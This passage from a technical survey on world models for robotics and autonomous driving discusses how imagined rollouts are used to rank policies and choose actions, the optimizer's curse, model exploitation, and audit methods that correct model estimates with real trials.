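L4 is the first level that requires the model to respond correctly to actions, and Yu and colleagues suggest it as a minimum for any world model meant for decisions. They illustrate this with three hypothetical models. The first generates beautiful videos but shows the same smooth grasp whatever the gripper does. The second generates flickering textures but correctly predicts whether the fingers touch the object and whether the lift succeeds. The third predicts abstract features and generates no images, yet it ranks policies well and supports accurate planning. The first model does well up to L3, but the other two are better for evaluating policies.

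The levels don't form a single scale, because they also differ in whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop and whether the policies are fixed or have been optimized inside the model. A model can pass one level without passing those below it. For example, a model that generates no images can't be scored at L0.

Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty papers on world models for robot learning, evaluation and planning, and found that most evidence was at L1 or L7. Only about a dozen papers tested policy ranking. Improvements at L7 are valuable but hard to attribute to the world model, because they also depend on the reward, the training method and the data.

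For laboratories that can't run a full set of tests, Yu and colleagues recommend ranking three to five policies of clearly different strength and running a few trials of different actions from matched starting positions. The ranking test is easy to pass, because a world model can rank widely separated policies correctly even if its error differs greatly between them. A laboratory that wants to compare similar checkpoints should therefore include some policies of similar strength.

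Visual metrics need no new robot trials, and they can expose problems such as vanishing objects or a drifting camera, which affect what both the policy and the judge see. One could therefore object that they are a good enough substitute for the higher levels of the ladder. Yu and colleagues accept that these metrics are useful diagnostics and may predict policy ranking in some settings, but argue that researchers should check this instead of assuming it. Hou and colleagues add that a model with limited realism can still be useful for evaluation, so a poor visual score alone isn't a reason to reject it. Hou and colleagues also want the field to agree on a small set of standard measures that includes policy ranking, since studies currently use different tests and are hard to compare.

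A laboratory could check a visual metric on its own robot by training several versions of its world model and running the same policies in each. If the versions with better subject consistency also have smaller differential errors, the metric can help the laboratory choose between later versions. It would need to repeat the check when the policies change, because a new policy may fail in situations the old ones never reached.

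## How are a planner's candidate actions compared before one is taken?

A planner uses a world model to choose a robot's or car's next action while the machine is running.

### The decision loop

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, set out a general version of the loop:

1. A policy takes in the current observation $o_t$ and the goal $g$ and proposes $M$ action sequences.
2. The world model generates a future for each sequence. Every future starts from the same observation.
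3. A judge scores the futures, and the planner picks the sequence with the highest score.
4. The machine carries out that sequence, or only its first part, and the loop starts again from a new observation.

In symbols, the planner picks

$$m^{\star} = \arg\max_{m}\; S\big(\hat A^{(m)}, \hat O^{(m)} \mid o_t, g\big),$$

where $\hat A^{(m)}$ is a candidate sequence, $\hat O^{(m)}$ is its imagined future and $S$ is the judge's score. Starting each round from a real observation limits drift, because errors in the generated video can't build up from one decision to the next.

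In *Driving into the Future*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) applied this loop to driving with a model called Drive-WM. They were worried about planners that learn only from expert drivers. Moving a car half a metre from the centre of its lane was enough to make one such planner propose an unreasonable path.

With Drive-WM, an existing planner proposes several paths and the world model generates surround-camera video of each. An object detector and a map predictor then process the generated video. The score for each path is the product of an object reward, which depends on the distance to other road users, and a map reward, which depends on the distance from the kerb and on keeping to the centre line. Because the two are multiplied, a path that nearly hits another car scores badly even if it stays in its lane. The planner keeps the best path, predicts further ahead from there, and chooses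 again. In one example, it first continues straight, then moves into the left lane because staying on course would bring it too close to the car in front.

### One scene and little time

Choosing an action is harder than ranking policies because the planner can compare its options in only one scene. Suppose two manoeuvres have true scores that differ by 0.1, and the model and judge together add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. The planner then picks the better manoeuvre about 76% of the time. If two policies were compared over 100 independent scenes with errors of the same size, each average would be off by only about 0.01, and the order would almost certainly be right.

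As with whole policies, generating more futures for each candidate averages out the video model's randomness but not its consistent mistakes.

Starting every candidate from the same point helps somewhat, because an error that changes all their scores equally doesn't affect the choice, just as shared errors cancel when two policies are compared. Choosing the worse of two nearly equally good candidates also does little harm. But a planner's candidates often differ only slightly, perhaps by half a metre of sideways movement or a slightly later stop, and *WorldSimProbe* found that models often understate the effect of a changed action.

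A planner also can't spend long generating video before it chooses an action, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second.

### ReSim learns from dangerous driving

Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) built the driving world model *ReSim* and a judge for comparing proposed paths. Recordings of competent drivers contain few collisions, so they added simulated ones to the training data. The full set includes 4 million clips from OpenDV, a collection of online driving videos; 85,000 from NAVSIM, a set of real drives with precisely recorded paths; and 88,000 from CARLA, a driving simulator.

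About half of the CARLA clips show hazardous driving. In these clips, an expert program drives for one second, then another program takes over for four. The second program may turn off course, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and accelerate into the car in front. The hazardous clips make up only about 1% of the whole dataset.

During training, ReSim always receives the car's future path for CARLA clips but for only half of the NAVSIM clips. This lets it learn to predict ordinary driving when it has no path to follow, without learning to produce crashes unprompted.

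Yang and colleagues also made two changes to improve the motion. A video model can remove light noise simply by averaging neighbouring frames, which teaches it little about how things move, so they trained more often on heavily noised video. They also added a loss that compares changes between frames:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dynamics}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{i=1}^{N-j}\frac{1}{s}\,\big\lVert (d^{\,i+j}-d^{\,i}) - (x^{\,i+j}-x^{\,i}) \big\rVert^2\Big].$$

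Here $x^i$ is frame $i$ of the compressed real video, $d^i$ is the model's prediction of it, $N$ is the number of compressed frames and $s$ is the average size of the change over that interval. The longer intervals help with behaviour that develops slowly, such as giving way.

To test whether the generated car follows its path, they used 540 clips from Waymo's public dataset, which ReSim hadn't trained on. A separate network estimated the car's path from each generated video, and they measured its distance from the true path:

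| Video | Path given to the model | No path given |
|---|---|---|
| Real recording | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Vista | 1.89 | 5.68 |
| ReSim without simulated data | 1.18 | 1.47 |
| ReSim | 0.86 | 1.13 |

The network has an error of 0.58 even on real video, so a perfect world model would also score about 0.58. When the path is given, ReSim's error is 54% lower than Vista's. The simulated data accounts for about a third of that improvement, and the rest comes from other differences between the models.

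All the paths in this test came from real recordings, which contain little dangerous driving. For hazardous paths, Yang and colleagues asked 15 people to compare videos from Vista and both versions of ReSim. The full version got the most votes for realism and for following the path. These votes are good evidence that ReSim's car goes where the path leads, but viewers couldn't check whether a real collision would have happened the same way.

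### Video2Reward and the choice between two policies

ReSim uses Video2Reward to give each video a single score. Video2Reward passes the video through DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that Yang and colleagues left unchanged, and a small network then turns the output into a score. They trained the small network on 35,000 CARLA clips to predict the simulator's infraction score, which penalizes collisions, running red lights, leaving the road and driving too slowly.

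These scores come only from the simulator, but ReSim's predictions look like real video, so Yang and colleagues rely on DINOv2's general features to handle the difference. They also argue that this scoring method transfers more easily to other cars than Drive-WM's detectors, which depend on details such as camera placement.

The first test of ReSim with Video2Reward as a judge used 250 pairs of paths, each containing the path an expert had driven and a random path from another clip. It favoured the expert's path more reliably than the rival methods did. This is an easier test than planning, because a random path may be obviously wrong, whereas a planner's candidates usually all look reasonable.

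The selection test was closer to real use. Two driving policies, TransFuser and LTF, each proposed a path, ReSim generated a video of each, and the planner took the path with the higher Video2Reward score. NAVSIM's own score for the chosen path is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12},$$

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision and C for comfort. Results are usually multiplied by 100. A path that causes a collision or leaves the road scores close to zero.

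Yang and colleagues used 300 scenes in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. The oracle always picks the better path, and always using the same policy scores only about half as much, so the failing paths must score about 1 on average. We can therefore estimate how often each method chose correctly, assuming that its mistakes weren't concentrated in unusual scenes:

| Method | PDMS | Estimated correct choices |
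|---|---|---|
| Always LTF | 47.2 | 50% |
| Always TransFuser | 47.7 | 50% |
| Vista's uncertainty reward | 59.2 | 63% |
| Average of the two policies | 66.8 | does not choose |
| ReSim without simulated data | 69.7 | 74% |
| ReSim | 74.1 | 79% |
| Oracle | 94.2 | 100% |

The paper reports this gain as 25% in its abstract and 55.3% in its introduction. The rise from 47.7 to 74.1 is 26.4 points, or 55.3% of 47.7. The 25% appears to be the gain in points, loosely rounded, since the abstract also reports a 2.0-point gain in planning as 2%.

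Neither figure measures how much a car would gain in ordinary driving, because the test includes only scenes where the choice matters. Over the full NAVSIM test, TransFuser and LTF both score about 84, which leaves far less room for improvement. Simply averaging the two policies, without a world model, gives 66.8, which is 7.3 points below ReSim. Adding the simulated data led to about 14 more correct choices out of 300, which could be due to chance.

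ReSim is also far too slow to use in a moving car, because one four-second video takes two minutes to generate on an A100 GPU. For now, it is more useful for comparing proposed paths offline.

### Planners fast enough for a car

A planner can save time by predicting only what it needs for the decision. *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WoTE, which combines camera and laser-scanner data into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid of features instead of generating video. The grid represents the scene from above and can be as small as 8 by 8 cells.

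WoTE starts from 256 typical paths, found by grouping the paths of expert drivers, and adjusts each to the current scene. Its world model then predicts the grid two and four seconds ahead for every path. A reward network uses the current and predicted grids to estimate the five parts of the NAVSIM score and how closely the path resembles expert driving. The whole process takes 18.7 milliseconds on one GPU. Cutting the number of paths to 64 saves only 1.5 milliseconds, because the GPU processes them in parallel.

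Real recordings show only one future per scene, so the model can't learn from them what the other 255 paths would cause. Li and colleagues used nuPlan, a traffic simulator, to calculate the future map and score for each path. WoTE therefore learns the simulator's assumptions about how other people drive.

Its ablation is the clearest test of what imagined futures add. Without any scoring of paths, the NAVSIM score was 81.0. Scoring them from the present scene alone raised it to 83.2, and adding imagined futures raised it to 85.6, so they contributed 2.4 of the 4.6 points gained. Most of that contribution depended on predicting the future in stages. When the model jumped straight to four seconds ahead, the score was 84.0, only 0.8 points better than with no imagined future.

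*MindDrive* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model's predictions to improve candidate paths before scoring them. The world model predicts how the scene would change for each typical path, and a second network adjusts the path based on that prediction. A small VLM then scores the improved paths for safety, comfort and efficiency. It receives the scene and the paths as compressed features and outputs scores directly, which avoids the delay of generating written reasons.

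The system scored 84.1 on NAVSIM with neither imagined futures nor a VLM judge, 86.6 with only the imagined futures, 87.7 with only the judge and 88.9 with both. The imagined futures added 2.5 points without the judge but only 1.2 with it. A better judge can therefore provide some of the same benefit as imagined futures.

WoTE trains its reward network to predict the same quantities that make up the NAVSIM score, so some of its advantage over planners that only imitate drivers comes from being trained on the test's own criteria. A fairer comparison is with Hydra-MDP, which also learns to predict the score but evaluates 8,192 paths using only the present scene. Hydra-MDP scored 86.5 on the full test. WoTE's paper reports a score of 88.3 in its results table but 87.1 in its text, so WoTE's lead is either 1.8 or 0.6 points.

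### Checking the actions nobody took

A driving log can't show whether a planner rejected a better action. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving*, a 2026 paper, tests this with a benchmark that uses MetaDrive, another driving simulator. The benchmark starts from each logged situation, simulates the paths and speeds a planner could have chosen, and records whether each was safe over the next few moments.

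The most important error here is a false-safe verdict, in which the model approves a dangerous action. In a small-scale test, a model trained only on positive examples reached a very low validation loss but still approved many dangerous actions. Lambert and colleagues measured the same objective mismatch.

The paper's own model, NeSyWM, adds explicit risk variables and penalties for breaking safety rules. It also learns to rank the candidate actions, and a final filter blocks any action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. On held-out data, the rule-based training substantially reduced how often the model classified unsafe actions as safe. This is evidence that training a model on the decision itself can help, but it covers only short-term safety in a simplified simulator.

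### Why other road users must react

Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a junction while another car crosses, and a planner considers going first. In reality, the other driver would probably brake. But if the simulation replays the other car's recorded path, that car drives straight on and the two collide. Replay therefore favours whatever the original driver did, because the recorded traffic fits only that manoeuvre.

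A planner that predicts the traffic once and uses that prediction for every candidate makes a mistake similar to replaying a recorded future, because the other road users don't react to the candidate being tested. *SafeDrive* avoids this by simulating the most important road users separately for each path. Even with separate simulations, a dangerous cut-in will look safe if the other cars always make room or, as *AD-R1* found with optimistic world models, vanish before a collision.

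*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo et al., 2026), from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, trained a video model to predict these reactions. Motion is hard to learn from a driver's view because cars hide one another and distant cars barely move in the image. The model therefore generates two videos together, a realistic view from the car and a top-down diagram that shows roads as lines and vehicles as boxes. Two networks exchange information while generating the videos, so the diagram can guide how the cars move and the realistic view can supply details such as traffic lights.

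The diagram also helps the model follow a proposed path. At each stage, BirdDreams shifts and rotates its latest diagram to show how the scene would look if only the planner's car moved, then uses the result as a guide to predict how everyone else moves. When given recorded paths, BirdDreams had an average position error 35% lower than that of the closest NVIDIA model and 60% lower than Vista's.

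Seo and colleagues then gave BirdDreams manoeuvres that differed from the recording. In selected examples, a crossing car stopped when the planner's car went ahead, and a following car slowed after the planner's car cut in. They also ran a blind comparison with a version of the NVIDIA model that generates only the driver's view. Both models received a map of the road. In 375 judgements, 25 viewers found the other vehicles more realistic in BirdDreams 57% of the time and in the NVIDIA version 24% of the time, with the rest tied.

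The viewers' reasons show where the improvement lies:

| Problem reported | Driver's view only | BirdDreams |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion | 27% | 9% |
| Unnatural driving | 24% | 6% |
| No appropriate reaction | 19% | 11% |

The gain was smallest for reactions, the problem that matters most when comparing manoeuvres. Viewers also judged whether the traffic looked plausible, but their judgments don't show how often a real driver would brake. Seo and colleagues didn't test whether a planner would make better choices with BirdDreams.

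In one example, the same starting image and path led to a collision with one random seed but not with another, so a single future per action isn't enough. Suppose one manoeuvre leads to a crash 10% of the time and another 20%. With ten futures for each, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the true 10-point difference. With 200 each, it falls to 3.5 points, but few video models could generate that many before the planner has to act.

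Varied futures are also useful when something is hidden, such as the red car in the side street in Zhang, Cui and colleagues' example. The planner can't tell as it approaches whether the car is there, so a good world model should generate some futures with the car and others without it. To choose between candidate actions, it is enough to predict what would happen if the planner took each one, which is prediction under intervention.

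### Does better video lead to better decisions?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested this in simulated homes and with a simulated robot arm. A large vision-language model proposed and chose actions, first without a world model and then with one of up to 17 image or video generators serving as the world model. The tasks were to identify a partly hidden object, find the place shown in a photograph, answer questions by exploring, and move objects with the arm.

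| Task | Without a world model | Best result with one |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find a place from a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answer questions by exploring | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Move objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The photograph task best isolates the choice of actions, because in the object and question tasks the VLM also used the generated views as extra evidence for its answer. With each of the 16 generators tested on the photograph task, the VLM succeeded more often than it did alone, although for five of them the gain was less than two percentage points. The best generator added about 16 successes in 144 attempts.

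The robot-arm result is only four more successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. None of the generators improved the arm's success rate until Zhang and colleagues trained them further on recordings of the tasks. Predicting how a room looks from another position is much easier than predicting whether a gripper will hold an object. A weaker policy for the arm gained far more, rising from 24.0% to 44.7%, but this only matched the VLM without a world model.

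The visual quality of a model's video was a poor predictor of task success. The 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 helped the VLM identify 58.3% of the hidden objects. Stable Video Diffusion, about a tenth of the size, reached 61.0% after further training on recordings that paired movements with camera images. The same training raised Wan2.1 to 62.6%. Shang and colleagues found a similar pattern in WorldArena, where the commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 produced the best-looking video but had little advantage on measures related to robot tasks.

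World-in-World's claim that controllability matters more than visual quality warrants some caution. The paper measures visual quality with networks trained to predict which images people like, and controllability by how closely the predicted images match the true ones. It therefore compares attractiveness with accuracy, and accuracy also depends on the quality of the generator. The best result on hidden objects came from Runway Gen-4, a commercial model that received only text instructions and no further training.

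Generating more futures also helped the planner identify objects. Its success rate rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when it used Stable Video Diffusion an average of 11 times per attempt instead of three. A planner with a slow model therefore has to choose between generating better videos and generating more of them.

### Putting the outcome into words

A VLM can often judge an outcome in a picture but can't easily predict what a list of motor commands will do. *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025) therefore introduces FOREWARN, a system in which a robot policy proposes several action sequences and a world model predicts the result of each as a compressed state. A VLM then describes these results in words and picks the sequence that best suits the task. If a person wants a mug handed over by its handle, for example, the policy may generate several good grasps, and the VLM can choose the right one,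 so the policy doesn't need retraining.

The vision-language model (VLM) receives the world model's compressed states instead of generated images, so it has to learn what those states mean. FOREWARN fine-tunes the VLM and the layer that feeds it the states, and leaves the world model unchanged. Skipping video generation saves time, but the VLM's written description of a predicted outcome can omit a detail that matters, such as how firmly the robot's fingers hold the mug.

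Web agents, programs that carry out tasks in a browser, can compare actions without generating images. WebDreamer (2024) has a language model describe what each possible click would probably change on the page, then scores the descriptions and clicks on the most promising option. Trying every option for real would be risky because an agent can't always undo a purchase or a sent message. But the language model has to guess what an unfamiliar website will do, and a fluent description of the wrong page can mislead the agent, just as a hallucinated success can mislead a robot planner.

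### How much imagination adds

Driving offers the best comparison with planners that don't imagine futures, because many teams report results on NAVSIM. Sun and colleagues compared four planners that use the same type of image network. TransFuser and DiffusionDrive choose a path without predicting how the scene would respond to it:

| Planner | Imagines futures | Full test | Safety-critical scenes | Hard scenes |
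|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | No | 84.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| DiffusionDrive | No | 88.1 | 66.1 | 63.2 |
| WoTE | Yes | 88.3 | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| MindDrive | Yes | 88.9 | 67.5 | 72.7 |

On the full test, the two planners with world models lead DiffusionDrive by only 0.2 and 0.8 points. On the hard scenes, which use a stricter version of the score, they lead by 3.5 and 9.5 points, but WoTE falls slightly behind on the safety-critical ones. These gaps don't measure the effect of imagination alone, because the planners also differ in how they generate and score paths. The ablations measure that effect more directly, and there it is 1.2 to 2.5 points.

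NAVSIM may understate the benefit, because in its standard test the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. A planner that correctly predicts that another driver will brake gets no credit. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that progress is hard to interpret unless planners are tested on the same benchmark. They also treat realistic generation and safe path selection as separate abilities.

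Li and colleagues tested WoTE's method in the CARLA simulator, where each action affects what the car encounters next. They added imagined futures and path scoring to TCP, an existing planner, and drove 220 short routes, each with one dangerous situation. The number of routes completed without a fault rose from 66 to 69. That difference is too small to establish a benefit, and it combines the effects of path scoring and imagined futures.

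## What goes wrong when the top-scoring policy is chosen, and can real trials catch it?

An engineer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest predicted success rate, like a planner that takes the highest-scoring path, is picking the largest of several imperfect estimates, and the largest estimate is usually too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It arises even when the world model is right on average, since the top policy often ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its score is too high.

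### The optimizer's curse in numbers

Suppose the true success rates of a group of policies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of five points. The world model adds an error to each, with an average of zero and the same standard deviation. If both follow a normal distribution, picking the top score gives these results on average:

| Policies compared | Winner's predicted rate | Winner's true rate | Best policy's true rate |
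|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.0% | 52.0% | 52.8% |
| 8 | 60.1% | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| 32 | 64.6% | 57.3% | 60.3% |

With 32 policies, the engineer expects a success rate of nearly 65% and gets 57%. The regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best one available, grows from 0.8 points to 3.0. Comparing more policies still helps in this example because the winner's true success rate keeps rising, but its predicted rate becomes less accurate.

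Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call the winner's overestimate a "selection tax". They study design problems such as choosing a neural network's architecture, but the mathematics applies whenever candidates are chosen by predicted score. If the prediction errors average zero and large ones are rare, the expected tax among $N$ candidates is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$, where $\sigma$ measures the size of the errors. This limit grows slowly, rising by about 40% when the number of candidates goes from 32 to 1,000.

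A few large errors can do much more damage. If a model predicts 999 policies perfectly but gives the top score to the worst one, its average accuracy is excellent, yet the worst policy gets chosen. Testing policies at random can easily miss such errors. If 1% of policies are badly overrated, a random sample of 20 will probably contain none of them, but a pool of 50 candidates has a 39% chance of containing at least one, which may then get the top score.

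Ma and Zhao therefore recommend checking the winners. In each round of their audit, the model picks a winner from a new pool of candidates, and a real evaluation compares it with one fresh candidate. Across 432 trained predictors, the results of 120 rounds had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with how well the predictor's choices turned out. For $R^2$, a standard measure of accuracy, the correlation was as low as 0.33. Few robotics laboratories could run 120 rounds, because each round needs two evaluations and evaluating one policy can take dozens of trials.

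### Training a policy against the model

The optimizer's curse affects even policies that nobody has adapted to the world model. Model exploitation can occur when engineers train a policy inside the model or use the model to search for good actions. Training favours any behaviour that raises the predicted score, including behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. If off-centre grasps lift the bar in the model but not in reality, the policy may learn to grasp off-centre. In an early example, a controller trained by Ha and Schmidhuber excelled in the learned model but failed in the real game.

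Training also leads the policy away from the recordings the world model learned from. *WoVR+* (2026), which trains VLAs in a world model, notes that exploration produces actions that the robot can carry out but that rarely appear in those recordings.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a better model could rule this out. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

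$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the real value and $\hat J$ the predicted one. The paper proves that on large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable, unless the model orders every policy correctly or gives them all the same value. The reason is geometric. If the change to a policy that most improves its predicted value differs in direction from the one that most improves its real value, some small change raises the first and lowers the second.

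This definition is broader than the usual meaning of exploitation because it covers any misordered pair, however small the difference. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not whether training will find them or how much harm they would do. The model may well order every pair correctly in a short list of policies, though the paper finds no general condition that guarantees this. The paper also proves that a relaxed form of exploitation is avoidable if the planning horizon is short enough.

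### The 45-policy experiment

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* tested selection, further training and audits on the same set of policies. It used two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a running half-cheetah and a walking two-legged figure, with the physics simulator standing in for the real world. For each task, the researchers ran three reinforcement-learning algorithms (SAC, TD3 and PPO) from three random starts and kept five checkpoints per run, which gave 45 policies.

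Their world model was a group of five networks trained on 500,000 recorded steps. It predicted the state of the simulated body rather than video, so vanishing objects and VLM judging errors couldn't affect the results. The researchers ran each policy for 128 episodes of 500 steps in the world model and compared its average return, or total reward, with its average over 50 episodes in the simulator.

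The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall correlation of 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker. Kendall's measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Of the 990 pairs, the model misordered about 19 for the cheetah and 99 for the walker.

The researchers drew 200 random pools at each of three sizes (8, 16 and 32 policies) and selected the policy the model scored highest in each pool. They then measured regret, the gap between the selected policy and the best one in the pool, on a normalized scale. On the cheetah task, average regret fell from 0.0011 with pools of 8 to 0.0001 with pools of 32. On the walker task, it rose from 0.047 to 0.083. A model that orders 90% of pairs correctly can therefore produce higher regret when the pool is larger.

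One or two overrated policies could explain the rise, because any given policy appears in 18% of the pools of 8 but 71% of the pools of 32. All the pools come from the same 45 policies and one world model per task, so the experiment shows that the curse can occur in practice but gives little evidence of how often it does.

The researchers then took ten policies per task and trained each for another 500 steps against the frozen world model:

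| Average change in return | Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| In the simulator | −22.4 | −28.5 |
| In the world model | −4.6 | −17.5 |

Here the predicted and real returns both fell on average, so the training failed even by the model's own measure. In exploitation as usually understood, the predicted return would rise while the real return fell. The result still shows that a world model can miss most of the harm from a bad update. One cheetah policy's real return dropped from 329 to 150 while its predicted return rose from 372 to 373. If those figures use the same scale as the averages, that policy alone accounts for about 80% of the total loss on its task.

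The test is weak evidence that exploitation is rare, because an optimizer that can't raise the predicted score has not searched very hard for the model's errors. A longer or better-tuned run might find them.

### Correcting the model with real trials

An audit is a real trial that checks or corrects the world model's verdict. The same paper proposes an audit method called RAVEL, which works as follows:

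1. Rank all the policies with imagined rollouts.
2. Take two leading policies and run both, in reality and in the model, from the same new starting conditions.
3. Use the results to correct the predicted gap between them.
4. Eliminate a policy only when a confidence interval based on the real trials shows that another is better.

For policies $i$ and $j$, the corrected gap is

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \hat J(\pi_i) - \hat J(\pi_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\big(G_i(x_k) - \hat G_i(x_k)\big) - \big(G_j(x_k) - \hat G_j(x_k)\big)\Big],$$

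where $G_i(x_k)$ is policy $i$'s real score from starting condition $x_k$ and $\hat G_i(x_k)$ is its score in the model. For example, the model predicts 65% for policy A and 60% for policy B. In 20 audits, A succeeds 10 times in reality and 13 times in the model, while B succeeds 12 times in both. The correction is −15 points, so B now leads by 10, although 20 trials leave that estimate very uncertain.

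The corrected gap is right on average however bad the model is, as long as the starting conditions represent those the robot will face. It is more precise when the model's errors vary less. Starting both policies from the same condition should improve precision if the model then makes similar errors for both, because those errors cancel in each audit.

The correlation between the two policies' errors averaged only 0.007 on the cheetah task and 0.090 on the walker task, and pairing changed the standard deviation by less than 3%. Over 500 steps, two policies that start in the same state soon move differently and run into different errors. The model's errors largely cancelled in the averages that determine the ranking, but not in individual episodes. A world model can therefore rank policies well without making a small number of audits much more informative.

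The audits also rarely settled a comparison. With two or four per comparison, RAVEL certified no choice on either task. With eight, it certified 13.2% on the cheetah task and still none on the walker task. The confidence intervals contained the true gap more than 99.7% of the time, which suggests that they were much wider than necessary. Their half-width is

$$u = B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big(2K(K-1)N/\delta\big)}{n}},$$

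where $K$ is the number of policies, $N$ the maximum number of audits per pair, $\delta$ the allowed chance of error and $B$ the largest possible value of the term in square brackets above. If trials count only as success or failure, $B$ is 2. With eight policies, eight audits and 95% confidence, the half-width comes to more than 300 percentage points, although two success rates can't differ by more than 100.

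Without certification, RAVEL still names a best guess. The researchers compared its regret with that of successive halving, which ignores the world model, gives every candidate a few real trials, drops the worse half and repeats:

| Real episodes | Cheetah, RAVEL | Cheetah, real trials only | Walker, RAVEL | Walker, real trials only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | – | 0.069 | – |
| 16 | 0.0031 | 0.0144 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
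| 32 | 0.0031 | 0.0048 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 64 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

On the walker task, the world model helped when there were few real episodes but hurt when there were 64. On the cheetah task, RAVEL beat real trials alone at every budget, but with 16 or 32 episodes it did worse than the uncorrected model, because the noise from a few audits was larger than the small errors they were meant to fix. On both tasks, RAVEL missed the target the researchers had set in advance, which was to halve the number of real episodes.

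Audits were no better at catching the damage from further training. Audits with two or four trials detected none of the cases in which the model and the simulator gave conflicting results on whether training had helped. Audits with eight trials detected two-thirds of these cases on the cheetah task and none on the walker task.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses real trials more efficiently. It sets a fixed limit on the chance of any ranking error and divides that limit among the pairs of policies. Once the trials settle one pair, its share passes to the pairs still undecided. The test remains valid whenever the engineer stops, so easy comparisons can end early and leave more trials for the close ones.

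A world model can supply the initial guess about which pairs will be easy, and those pairs start with a larger share. A wrong guess wastes trials but doesn't raise the chance of a false ranking above the limit the engineer set. *AnyRank* needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than other methods with comparable guarantees. Much of that saving may come from the better statistics, so it doesn't measure the world model's contribution.

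### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Engineers often want to know how frequently the winning policy will succeed, as well as whether it is the best. Prediction-powered inference estimates this from many cheap predictions and a small number of real results. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robot policies. In its simplest form, the estimate is

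$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big).$$

The first term is the average score over $N$ simulated trials. The second, called the rectifier, is the average of the real score $Y_i$ minus the simulated score $f(X_i)$ over $n$ trials run both in reality and in simulation. If the simulator overrates the policy by ten points, the rectifier lowers the estimate by about ten points.

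With enough simulated trials, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the rectifier. Simulation then saves real trials only if the difference $Y - f$ varies less than the real score $Y$ does. Badithela and colleagues measured both variances for policies that pick up household objects, with scores from 0 to 1 that give credit for partial success. To reach a standard error of 0.03, the number of real evaluations needed is the variance divided by $0.03^2$:

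| Policy | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of $Y$ | Variance of $Y - f$ | Needed without simulation | Needed with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 116 | 60 |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | 153 | 100 |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 16 | 32 |

With four starting positions, evaluating π0 needs $0.138/0.0009 \approx 153$ robot trials without simulation and $0.090/0.0009 = 100$ with it. Simulation no longer helped once the hardest starting position was dropped. The simulator had correctly found that position difficult, but π0 averaged 0.98 on the others, and the simulator couldn't predict the few remaining failures. (For the diffusion policy, each evaluation averages five robot trials with one object.)

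Badithela and colleagues report smaller savings, of more than 25% for the diffusion policy and more than 20% for π0. They used confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials, which are wider than intervals based on a standard error. Their simulator was a conventional physics engine, and they left video world models to future work.

A video model would have to predict individual trials well. If a policy succeeds half the time, the variance of $Y$ is 0.25. If each real trial has one imagined counterpart that also succeeds half the time, the variance of $Y - f$ equals the share of trials in which the two disagree, so simulation helps only if they agree more than 75% of the time. SC3-Eval's 56% match on individual trials is well below that, although it had to match four categories instead of two. Averaging several rollouts from each starting scene would help by removing some of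 the randomness from $f$.

A refinement called PPI++ gives less weight to predictions that correlate poorly with the real results, but estimating that weight from the same few real trials adds error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats using the $n$ real trials alone only if the correlation is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 trials and 0.13 for 60. *X4Val* (2026) trains a network on a few real results and many from other platforms, so that simulated trials can help even when they have no real counterpart.

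These methods evaluate one policy at a time, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on testing robot policies against each other, notes that they don't address comparison. RAVEL's corrected gap extends the same idea to the difference between two policies. With any method, engineers need fresh real trials to estimate the winner's success rate, because lucky successes in the trials that decided the winner would inflate the estimate.

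### Retraining the world model as the policy changes

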